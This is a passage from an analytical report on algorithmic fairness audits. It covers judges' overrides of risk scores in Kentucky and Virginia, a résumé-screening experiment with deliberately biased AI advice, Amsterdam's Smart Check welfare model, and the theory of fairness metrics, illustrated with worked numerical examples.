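The score penalized young people heavily. Being under 30 added 13 points, compared with 9 for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison as an adult. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how adopting the score changed the gaps between groups and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed its recommendations exactly.

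| Change after the score's adoption | Actual decisions | Recommendations followed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Incarceration of under-23s, relative to older defendants | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length of under-23s, relative to older defendants | +12% | +45% or +53% (the paper gives both) |
| Incarceration of Black defendants, relative to white defendants | No clear change | +3.7 points |
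| Sentence length of Black defendants, relative to white defendants | No clear change | About +8%, not statistically significant |

Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from incarceration than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. This prevented most of the extra incarceration that the score would have caused for young people.

Their discretion did not help Black defendants in the same way. The difference reported in Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) *Online Appendix* amounts to sentences about 12 percent longer for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The racial gap did not clearly grow statewide after 2002, probably because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, but it did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence.

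The results for exact compliance depend on how it is defined. In the simulation above, all low-risk defendants avoid custody. If those who would otherwise face prison get a short jail sentence instead, the racial effect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. In their appendix, incarceration falls by 19 points if every low-risk defendant avoids custody, and by 7 points if those facing prison get a year in jail. It rises by 5 points in another version, where each higher-risk defendant gets the average sentence for people with the same score and guideline sentence. This method probably assigns custody to many people whom real judges did not incarcerate.

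### Hiring with a biased adviser

Experiments let researchers give people deliberately biased advice, which they cannot do in real courts. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system whose racial bias the researchers controlled. The résumés were of similar quality and signaled race through names and memberships of affinity groups. The experiment covered 1,526 hiring scenarios with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates.

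Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favored one group, participants favored the same group in up to 90 percent of cases. Some were influenced even though they considered the system's advice poor or unimportant. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, as a form of anchoring, in which people start from the suggestion they are given and adjust it too little.

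Taking an implicit association test before the screening made participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people connect a race with, for example, high-status work. The experiment does not show whether this effect would last through months of ordinary recruiting.

The 90 percent figure may also overstate how far recruiters would follow such advice. The candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the system. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired has more reason to object when the system prefers a clearly weaker candidate. But hiring often involves choosing between similar candidates, and biased advice could influence those decisions without making anyone suspicious.

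### The records an audit needs

A test of Kentucky's score alone would give the same result whether or not judges followed the recommendation equally for all groups. To find unequal treatment, an auditor needs to know each defendant's group, the recommendation and the judge's final decision. The auditor also needs to know what happened afterwards, because some overrides may have had good reasons.

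Suppose the system recommends releasing 100 moderate-risk defendants from group A and 100 from group B. Judges override it for 20 people in A and 40 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 80 | 60 |
| Released, then missed court or were arrested again | 16 | 12 |
| Failure rate among those released | 20% | 20% |

The score looks calibrated and the decisions look unfair to group B. Judges jailed 40 of the 100 people in B, and 12 of the 60 they released failed. There are two possible explanations. Perhaps 20 of the 100 would have failed if released, and the judges jailed 8 of them along with 32 people who would have caused no trouble, which is no better than choosing at random. Or perhaps 36 would have failed, and the judges identified and jailed 24 of them using facts that the score left out.

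Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, a more lenient judge's records can help. Suppose such a judge receives 100 similar defendants from group B and releases 90. If 20 of the 100 would fail, at most 20 of those released will fail. If 36 would fail, at least 26 of those released will, even if all 10 people the judge jails would have failed.

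Courts often don't record all this information together. Kentucky's data do not show what the court officer told the judge, and Albright had to reconstruct the scores from their components. Virginia's sentencing data left out race, so Stevenson and Doleac matched the data to online court records by name, date and place. They could not do this for two counties. About 30 percent of the defendants who appeared eligible for the nonviolent score had no score on file.

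It can be unclear who made the decision. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before the judge approves it. An analyst who had only the system's score and the sentence would attribute the prosecutor's choices to the judge.

### When human review helps

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a central requirement for high-risk systems. A good argument for this is that a reviewer can learn facts the system never received, such as that an applicant forged a diploma. But the reviewer may also introduce prejudice or fear of blame into the decision. In Kentucky, the racial gap in bail was almost three times what it would have been if judges had followed the system's recommendations exactly.

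Reviewers seem most likely to correct advice that conflicts with a principle they already hold. Virginia's judges knew each defendant's age, and courts have long treated young people as less culpable, so the judges could object to a recommendation without understanding the algorithm. The bias in the hiring experiment was harder to notice, because it lay in a pattern of preferences among similar candidates. Doctors in the health program that predicted cost instead of illness could also use their own judgment, but they hardly changed the share of Black patients.

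Better knowledge of risk does not seem to explain why the Virginia judges departed from the score. Stevenson and Doleac built a second prediction tool and found no sign that judges were responding to the risks it identified. This evidence is weak, though, because a similar tool in their appendix was hardly more accurate than Virginia's own, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.58 (guessing would give 0.5). Judges could have known something important that neither tool measured.

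Whether the judges' leniency towards young people was a correction depends on the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, which is a reason for custody if the only aim is to prevent crime. But if punishment should also reflect culpability, their youth justifies some leniency, and the score's recommendation is unfair to a 20-year-old even when its prediction is accurate.

On that second view, a judge who spares the 20-year-old cancels the effect of the recommendation, but the recommendation is still unfair, like the low score in the forged-diploma example from Biewer and colleagues. An auditor looking only at final sentences would see a 4-point increase in young people's relative incarceration, although following the recommendations would have caused a 15-point increase. Whether a young defendant is protected also depends on which judge hears the case.

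## Amsterdam's welfare check: a repair that did not last

The manufacturer of the health algorithm tested its new label only on past data. Amsterdam's data scientists also tried their repair on real welfare applicants. They had found a bias in a model for screening applications, adjusted the training data and seen the bias nearly disappear in testing. When they used the adjusted model on applicants in 2023, new biases appeared against different groups.

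### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's initial review. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

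The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as earlier benefits, the value of the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, along with suspected proxies such as postal codes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

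The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether it had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later audited the model and described two weaknesses in these data in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgment. The data also covered only people who had already attracted suspicion, so more than 50 percent of the examples were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

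### Which errors the city wanted to equalize

The city decided that every group should bear the same burden of wrongful investigation. It measured this burden as the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, and not by the false positive rate. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
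| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict.

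The city's measure is more practical than the false positive rate because it requires investigating only the people the model flags. The false positive rate also depends on knowing which of the unflagged people had done nothing wrong. But a group with more real errors can score the same as another group on the city's measure and still have a higher false positive rate. Judging by the table, 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure on its own measure to 13.7 percent, the false positive rate would still have been 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 percent for Dutch ones.

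### The first test

The city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The results, from May 2022, showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, even though its inputs included neither nationality nor sex.

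The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had erred in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

One possible reason the model didn't reproduce the caseworkers' bias is that it learned from the results of the city's investigations, not from the caseworkers' choice of whom to investigate. Suppose caseworkers send 100 Western applicants to investigators on slight suspicion, and 40 turn out to have made errors. They send only 50 non-Western applicants, all on strong suspicion, and 35 turn out to have made errors. The error rate in the training data would then be 40 percent for Western applicants and 70 percent for non-Western applicants, even if the two groups make errors equally often overall. A model trained on these data could become biased against non-Western applicants,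 even though the caseworkers were biased against Western ones. The published results don't show whether this happened in Amsterdam.

### Reweighting the past investigations

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers used reweighting, which keeps every record and label but changes how much each record counts in training. The usual method works as follows, with the 150 invented records from the last example:

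1. Count the records for each combination of group and label.
2. Calculate how many records each combination would contain if the label had nothing to do with the group. Half of the 150 records have the label "worth investigating", so half of each group should have it.
3. Divide the expected number by the actual number to get the weight.
4. Train the model again, multiplying the cost of each mistake by the record's weight.

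| Group and label | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 35 | 25 | 0.71 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 15 | 25 | 1.67 |

Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights of the same combinations. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced a software toolkit for such repairs, demonstrates the method on income records. Before reweighting, the share of women with a high income was about 20 percentage points lower than the share of men. In the reweighted data, the gap was close to zero.

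Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so the weights could affect its scores only through other features. Suppose 40 of the 150 people have several addresses on file, and 30 of those 40 are non-Western. Within each nationality group, people with several addresses make errors as often as everyone else. Without weights, 25 of the 40 records with several addresses (63 percent) are labelled "worth investigating", compared with 50 of the other 110 (45 percent). The model would therefore treat having several addresses as a warning sign, even though it is only an indicator of nationality. With the weights, the share is 50 percent in both sets of records, and the number of addresses no longer affects the score.

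Reweighting removes the gap between the groups' label rates, whether that gap comes from prejudice, from the choice of whom to investigate or from a real difference in how often the groups make errors. It doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. Equal label rates in the training data also don't guarantee equal shares of wrongly flagged applicants, which is what the city wanted, so the developers had to test the new model.

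The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In its register entry, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city kept that claim when it last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot.

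But other gaps remained or grew. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which persisted. The share of flags that were wrong now differed substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened this gap too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, so it didn't know about the problem until the journalists' audit.

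Lighthouse Reports calls these tradeoffs unavoidable, which is broadly right for the conflict between fairness tests. But no theorem implies that a repair for migrants must harm parents. That harm occurred with these data, and a developer who had checked for it might have found weights that avoided it.

### The 2023 pilot

According to the Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and applicants with children than those without. The model led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, but a flagged application was hardly more likely to need investigating.

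The city's own account is more favorable. A city research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures. The two accounts might be compatible if, by "fewer false positives", the city meant that a smaller share of flags were wrong. For example, if caseworkers flagged 100 people and were wrong about 60, while the model flagged 200 and was wrong about 110, the share of wrong flags would fall from 60 to 55 percent, but 50 more people would face a needless investigation.

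Neither account directly compares the model with caseworkers. According to the audit's methodology, the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications. It could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier screening, when the applicants may have differed from those in the pilot.

### Why the bias may have reversed

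In the pilot, the model's mistakes fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and women. The results do not show why, and Lighthouse Reports says the decline in performance is hard to attribute to a particular cause.

The journalists think the model flagged so many applicants because the threshold was too low, given that cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. If half of the training examples but only 7 percent of real applications are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means a 56 percent chance in the training data but only about a 9 percent chance for a real applicant with the same features. Reweighting did not necessarily help, since the usual method changes the balance within each group but keeps the overall share of cases worth investigating the same. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold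 does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Perhaps the correction for nationality was too strong for the new applicants. The developers had set the weights to cancel a gap in old investigations, and if the gap was smaller in 2023, the same weights could have biased the model against Dutch nationals. But this doesn't readily explain the change for women. In testing, the reweighted model was still biased against men, so something else must have changed between that test and the pilot.

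A different mix of applicants could have reversed both gaps, even if the model treated each kind of person exactly as before. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model can treat migrants fairly as a group but still discriminate against migrant women. The following invented example shows how such hidden differences can matter when the mix of applicants changes.

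| | Share wrongly flagged | Applicants in the test | Applicants in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 15% | 100 | 160 |
| Western women | 5% | 100 | 40 |
| Non-Western men | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Non-Western women | 15% | 100 | 100 |

In the test, the model wrongly flags 10 percent of applicants in each group, Western and non-Western, men and women, so it looks fair by both nationality and sex. In the pilot, it wrongly flags 13 percent of Western applicants compared with 10 percent of non-Western ones, and 12 percent of women compared with 11 percent of men. The only change is that more of the Western applicants are men. To notice the problem in advance, the city would have needed results for each combination of nationality and sex.

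Chance may also have played a part, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22 percent. If the model treated men and women equally, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the probability would be about one in thirty. Most of the gaps that the journalists examined reversed, but one unusual sample could have affected several of these results together, because the journalists had data on only eight characteristics, including three age limits and two ways of classifying nationality.

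Finally, investigators decided whether each flag counted as wrong, and they may have judged the groups differently. Suppose the model flags 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group have made a real error. If investigators confirm all 50 errors by men but dismiss ten of the women's as trivial, the records will show 50 men and 60 women wrongly flagged. The model would look biased against women even though it had treated both groups alike. There is no direct evidence that investigators did this, but the city had already acknowledged that their labels were subjective.

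More detailed data might have ruled out some of these explanations, but European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. These covered only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show, for instance, how the model treated migrant women. The city also failed to reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the differences did not affect the main findings.

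It is also unclear how typical the reversal is. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence yet exists on how public-sector AI systems behave in use. Most cities would have missed such a reversal because they would not have repeated the bias test after the repair.

### The dispute over ending the pilot

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start. Its criticism led the developers to remove age and other features, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

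De Zwart also thought no technical repair could make the project acceptable. He objected to using data about past behavior to judge what people will do. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify this risk. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Its mistakes would do much less harm, since the wrong person might be offered help instead of getting a home visit.

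Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a broader case against risk profiling, which it defines as estimating how likely people are to break a rule. Amnesty objects that profiling singles people out using statistics about others rather than concrete evidence about their own conduct. It argues that technical measures can never remove all bias from data shaped by an unequal society, and it calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security.

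Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed on April 17, 2024. Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, and some of his colleagues would have preferred to test for about another year.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

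Berkers is right that ending the pilot did not end unfair treatment. His argument also weakens the claim that the model's bias alone was enough reason to reject it, because that bias should be compared with the caseworkers'. The reweighted model looked fairer than caseworkers in testing, but the pilot could not confirm this. Berkers's argument does not address de Zwart's point about usefulness. By the journalists' figures, the model led to more investigations but was not much better at finding the right people, so it offered little benefit to justify the risk. If the city's more favorable evaluation was correct, the case for another year of testing was stronger. Amnesty's objection would apply whichever evaluation was correct, and even to a model with equal error rates.

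The caseworkers' bias remains a problem in either case. Groot Wassink wrote in a 2024 letter to the city council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*) that the city could not prevent bias altogether because everyone has it. The letter describes existing safeguards, such as a second person checking every decision. It also says the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin, which may protect them but makes bias by ethnic origin harder to detect.

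The letter announces a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. Random checks can show how often each group really makes errors, because nobody's suspicions influence the choice of cases. The IRS study relied on random audits for the same reason. But if only 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks will find about 30 cases of fraud, too few for a reliable comparison between groups. The city does not appear to have published any results from this pilot. It had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

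## What the cases share: what each fairness test can and cannot detect

Amsterdam's adjusted model passed the city's bias test and then produced new biases in use. Most of the other systems had also passed some test before anyone found the unfairness. The table lists the systems roughly by where the unfairness arose, from conditions in the world to the final decision.

| Case | Main source of unfairness | Test that missed it | Evidence that revealed it | What remained after a repair |
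|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | World, and possibly arrest records | Equal precision | Error rates by race | No repair tried |
| Mortgage credit scores | Input data | Default rates of borrowers who barely qualified | Accuracy by group, checked against repayment of other debts | Most of the accuracy gap, after retraining |
| Pulse oximeters | Input data | Standard accuracy figure | Arterial blood tests | Unknown, because better devices are still prototypes |
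| Health program | Target variable | Calibration against cost | Diagnoses and laboratory tests | 16 percent of the excess illness |
| Tax audits | Target variable and input data | Share of audits that changed the tax | Estimated race and random audits | Unknown, with no results by May 2025 |
| Face classification | Training data | Overall accuracy on standard benchmarks | Error rates by sex and skin type | Error rates of 1.5 to 17 percent for darker-skinned women |
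| Police face searches | Training data, probably | Share of searches that found the right person | Searches for people not in the database | Gaps outside a certain range of thresholds |
| Welfare applications in Amsterdam | Training data | Bias test on past investigations | Pilot with real applicants | New gaps, against women and Dutch nationals |
| Résumé screening | System | Changed names in simple prompts | Changed names in realistic prompts | Gaps of up to 2.5 points |
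| Bail in Kentucky | Human decision | Any test of the score alone | Judges' decisions before and after a new law | No repair tried |

Most of these tests correctly measured what they covered. The health algorithm did predict cost about equally well for Black and white patients, and the police algorithm did find 99 percent of the people in the database. The results were misleading because the tests left out the information that later revealed the problem.

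### Different histories, same records

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reduces most decision systems to a few variables: a person's recorded features, their group, the outcome, the prediction and the decision. Each of the main fairness tests uses some of these variables, but none uses a person's actual ability or health, or information about how the records were produced. So, as with the arrest records behind COMPAS, a test gives the same result for any two histories that produce the same records.

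Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a training program. Assessors label 500 people in A and 300 in B as qualified, and a model learns to reproduce these labels exactly. B's lower number has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps B also had 500 qualified applicants and the assessors overlooked 200 of them, or perhaps B's schools were so poor that only 300 of its applicants became qualified.

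| Test | If assessors overlooked 200 people | If B's schools were poor |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails (50% and 30% selected) | Fails (50% and 30% selected) |
| Equalized odds, using the labels | Passes | Passes |
| Calibration, using the labels | Passes | Passes |
| True positive rate, using actual qualification | 100% in A, 60% in B | 100% in both |

Each explanation could also account for part of the gap. If *n* people in B are qualified, including the 300 with the label, the true positive rate in B is 300/*n*. If the assessors overlooked 100 qualified people and poor schools explain the rest of the gap, *n* is 400 and the rate is 75 percent. The records fit all of these possibilities equally well.

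The right repair depends on what caused the gap between the groups. If the assessors overlooked qualified people, new assessors could relabel the files, and a retrained model would select 500 people from each group. If the schools were poor, careful relabeling would produce the same 300 names, and the program would need to offer preparatory classes or change its entry requirements. Adding 200 randomly chosen rejected people from B would satisfy demographic parity in either case, but about 57 of them would be qualified if the assessors had overlooked 200 of the 700 rejected people, and none would be if the schools were poor.

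New evidence could show whether the labels are right. Independent assessors could re-examine 50 randomly chosen files from B's rejected applicants. They would find about 14 qualified people if the original assessors had overlooked 200, and none if the labels were right. Blood tests provided this kind of evidence for oximeters, and random audits provided it for the IRS.

A check on individual fairness can also help if the overlooked people had the same grades as qualified people in A, because it would show that the model treated similar records differently. But if the assessors also gave the grades, the overlooked people would look unqualified in their records, and the model would pass the check.

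### What more detailed data cannot settle

An auditor who collects more columns of data may still need new assessments. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced equalized odds. They constructed two imaginary worlds, described here as loan markets. In both, the two groups are the same size, and 88 percent of one group repays, compared with 12 percent of the other.

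In the profiling world, the lender knows each borrower's financial activity and the language they speak at home. The language helps predict repayment only because it identifies the borrower's group. The most accurate score adds 1 to financial activity for borrowers in the group that repays more often and subtracts 1 for borrowers in the other group. In the income world, repayment depends directly on income, which tends to be higher in one group. The most accurate score there is income alone.

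In the profiling world, two borrowers can have the same financial activity, 0.5, but belong to different groups. They then score 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment chances of 95 and 27 percent. Many people would call that stereotyping. In the income world, two borrowers with incomes of 1.5 and −0.5 on the same scale get the same two scores and have the same repayment chances, but their scores differ because one of them earns more.

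Hardt and colleagues proved that the outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both worlds. The most accurate score therefore fails equalized odds and passes calibration in both. In the profiling world, a lender can satisfy equalized odds by ignoring language, which seems fair. In the income world, the lender has to adjust income by group to satisfy it, so two people from different groups who earn the same get different scores.

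Seeing the features doesn't help an auditor much. A dataset could contain language, financial activity and income, with income equal to the sum of the other two, and both explanations would still fit. The auditor needs to know what the columns mean and which of them affect repayment.

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces the difficulty to a gap between people and their records. For example, a college may care about perseverance but can only observe answers to a questionnaire. Because nobody can measure this gap directly, people rely on assumptions about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that records reflect the qualities that matter. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in those qualities, so any difference between groups in the records is a distortion.

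Individual fairness requires treating similar records similarly, while demographic parity requires groups to have equal results. Choosing between them requires taking a position on how the records came about. If the records are accurate, treating similar records similarly is fair, and forcing equal results is unfair to the better-qualified group. If the records exaggerate the difference between groups, treating similar records similarly carries that exaggeration into the decisions. Equalizing results removes the exaggeration if the groups are in fact equal.

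That position can also involve a value judgment. Friedler and colleagues note that a college could try to admit people by their abilities when they apply or by their potential at birth. If B's schools were poor, the 300 labels in the training program are correct about present skills but may badly understate potential at birth. Even someone who knew the complete history would have to decide whether the program should reward present skills or potential at birth.

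### Repairs that hold only for some people or some parts

The training program's records covered everyone who applied, but many datasets include only people whom an earlier decision-maker selected, such as borrowers who got a loan. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed that adjusting a model to equalize error rates between groups in such a dataset can still leave those rates unequal in the population.

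Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 innocent people. In each group, 20 people have a suspicion score of 5, 80 have a score of 4, and the rest score lower. In group A, police stop only the 100 people with a 4 or 5. In group B, they stop the 100 people with a 4 or 5 and another 400 with lower scores. A developer then sets a cutoff for each group so that the model wrongly flags 20 percent of the innocent people in that group's police records. The model therefore flags the 20 people with a 5 in A and all 100 people with a 4 or 5 in B. If police apply the model to everyone, it will wrongly flag 2 percent of innocent people in A and 10 percent in B. Police required more suspicion to stop people in A than in B, and the adjusted model still requires a higher score to flag people in A.

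Kallus and Zhou tested this on New York's Stop, Question and Frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on the stop records to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. Then they used population data to estimate the rates for the whole city, which were 11 percent for non-Hispanic white people, 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that race and police precinct account for the main differences between the people stopped and everyone else.

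Developers can use the same population data to improve the repair by giving extra weight to records of people who are underrepresented in police stops. In the example, each low-scoring person from B would count 2.25 times, because 400 of them stand in for 900. But the records contain no low-scoring people from A, and weighting cannot add them. Kallus and Zhou also consider suitable population data rare. Amsterdam trained its model only on people who had already attracted suspicion, so its repair may have failed in a similar way.

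A system that is fair by itself can also be part of an unfair process. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes advertisers competing for one space on a web page. Nina and Omar are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement half the time. A seller of household goods bids for Nina 80 percent of the time and for Omar 20 percent, because Nina buys more household goods. If the seller always outbids the employer, Nina sees the job advertisement 10 percent of the time and Omar 40 percent. An auditor who examined either advertiser separately would find that it had treated Nina and Omar fairly for its own purpose.

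College admissions can produce a similar result. Suppose one student has a 10 percent chance of admission at each of five colleges, a slightly better student has a 20 percent chance, and their difference in ability justifies that ten-point gap. If the colleges decide independently, the students' chances of getting into at least one are 41 and 67 percent, a gap of 26 points. But if there are two colleges and the students' chances at each are 60 and 70 percent, their chances of getting into at least one are 84 and 91 percent, so the gap narrows from ten points to seven.

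The effect of combining fair parts depends on the numbers and on how the parts interact. Dwork and Ilvento also give methods that preserve fairness. For example, the web page could choose one advertiser at random before either bids. Nina and Omar would then each see the job advertisement 25 percent of the time, but the page would show fewer advertisements overall.

### Comparing only the final decisions

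A regulator might try to avoid these difficulties by comparing only final decisions across groups. This comparison can reflect unfairness from any part of the chain, needs little data, and includes the human decision. In Kentucky, it revealed a racial gap that no test of the score could have shown. But equal results do not prove that a process is fair, and if results differ, the regulator still has to find out what went wrong.

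Ferrara points out that a model can favor a group because of one feature and penalize it because of another, leaving the overall selection rates equal. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and a model selects exactly the 50 qualified men. Among the women, it wrongly rejects 15 qualified candidates who took career breaks and accepts 15 unqualified candidates who list volunteer work. The model selects 50 percent of each sex, so comparing selection rates would not reveal these errors. Equalized odds would detect them if the employer had reliable outcomes for everyone, because the true positive rate is 70 percent for women and 100 percent for men.

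Ferrara also proposes a test based on how much each feature contributes to each prediction, which the auditor calculates using Shapley values. The auditor then trains a second model to predict people's groups from these contributions. If it does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal. However, the test can also give a positive result when a model uses a legitimate feature that is unevenly distributed between groups. If poor schools lower B's test scores, test scores will contribute differently to predictions for A and B, and the second model can use that difference.

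Unfairness can also affect only part of a group. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a seller of household goods outbids an employer to advertise to new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see its job advertisement and bids more for women in general. Suppose the advertisement then reaches 50 of 100 men, 50 of 60 women who are not new mothers, and none of 40 new mothers. Men and women now see it at the same rate, even though no new mothers do. The employer may not be allowed to collect the information it would need to notice this.

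Buyl and De Bie explain that auditors cannot practically compare every possible subgroup, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 subgroups, so Amsterdam's pilot, with nearly 1,600 applications, would have had fewer than two people in each on average. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance which groups to examine. Amsterdam did not examine parents and missed the bias against them. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker who expected to learn of such problems from angry complaints online.

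In other cases, a gap between groups may be justified or may have another source. The University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women in fall 1973, but most departments in Buyl and De Bie's example accepted women at a higher rate than men. Women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose one department accepts 60 percent of applicants and another accepts 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women apply to the second, the university accepts 52 percent of men and 28 percent of women.

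Looking at each department separately is useful but doesn't explain why women applied where they did. This kind of adjustment can also hide unfairness if it uses a biased record. In the training program, an auditor who compares only people with the same label will find no gap, even if the assessors overlooked 200 people in B. Ferrara's method for auditing rankings whose formula is secret has the same limitation. It tests whether group membership still affects people's ranks after adjusting for relevant features, so it depends on those features being sound.

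### Examining an algorithm instead of a person

Finding the cause of a gap may be easier when an algorithm is involved. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decision-makers may lie about their reasons or not know them. An investigator can rerun an algorithm in seconds with only an applicant's sex changed, without understanding the code, but can't have a manager repeat last year's decision that way.

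One way to explain a gap in hiring is to distinguish between two algorithms. The trainer learns from past data and produces the screener, which is a scoring rule. An investigator can check whether the trainer had a reasonable outcome to predict and suitable inputs, and whether the screener predicts that outcome as well as those inputs allow. Any gap that these choices do not explain may come from disadvantages outside the process, such as poor schools.

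Detecting unfairness requires records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organizations store an algorithm's training data and other components, and they warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without such rules. The cases support them. Researchers used the health algorithm's full records to find its flaw, while gaps in Amsterdam's records hampered the audit there.

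Good records can also show when a model needs information about race. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students from one racial group. Only a model that is given the students' race can learn that this group gets better college grades than its letters suggest, and correct for the difference. The correction works only if the college grades are fair, because the model uses them as labels.

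Their argument is therefore most convincing for unfairness that the system adds and for an obviously poor choice of target variable, and less convincing for biased labels. In the training program, even a perfect copy of the organization's data and code would be the same whether the assessors had overlooked people or the schools were poor. When people make the final decision, stored records can show each time they overrode the algorithm, but not why.

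### Causal methods

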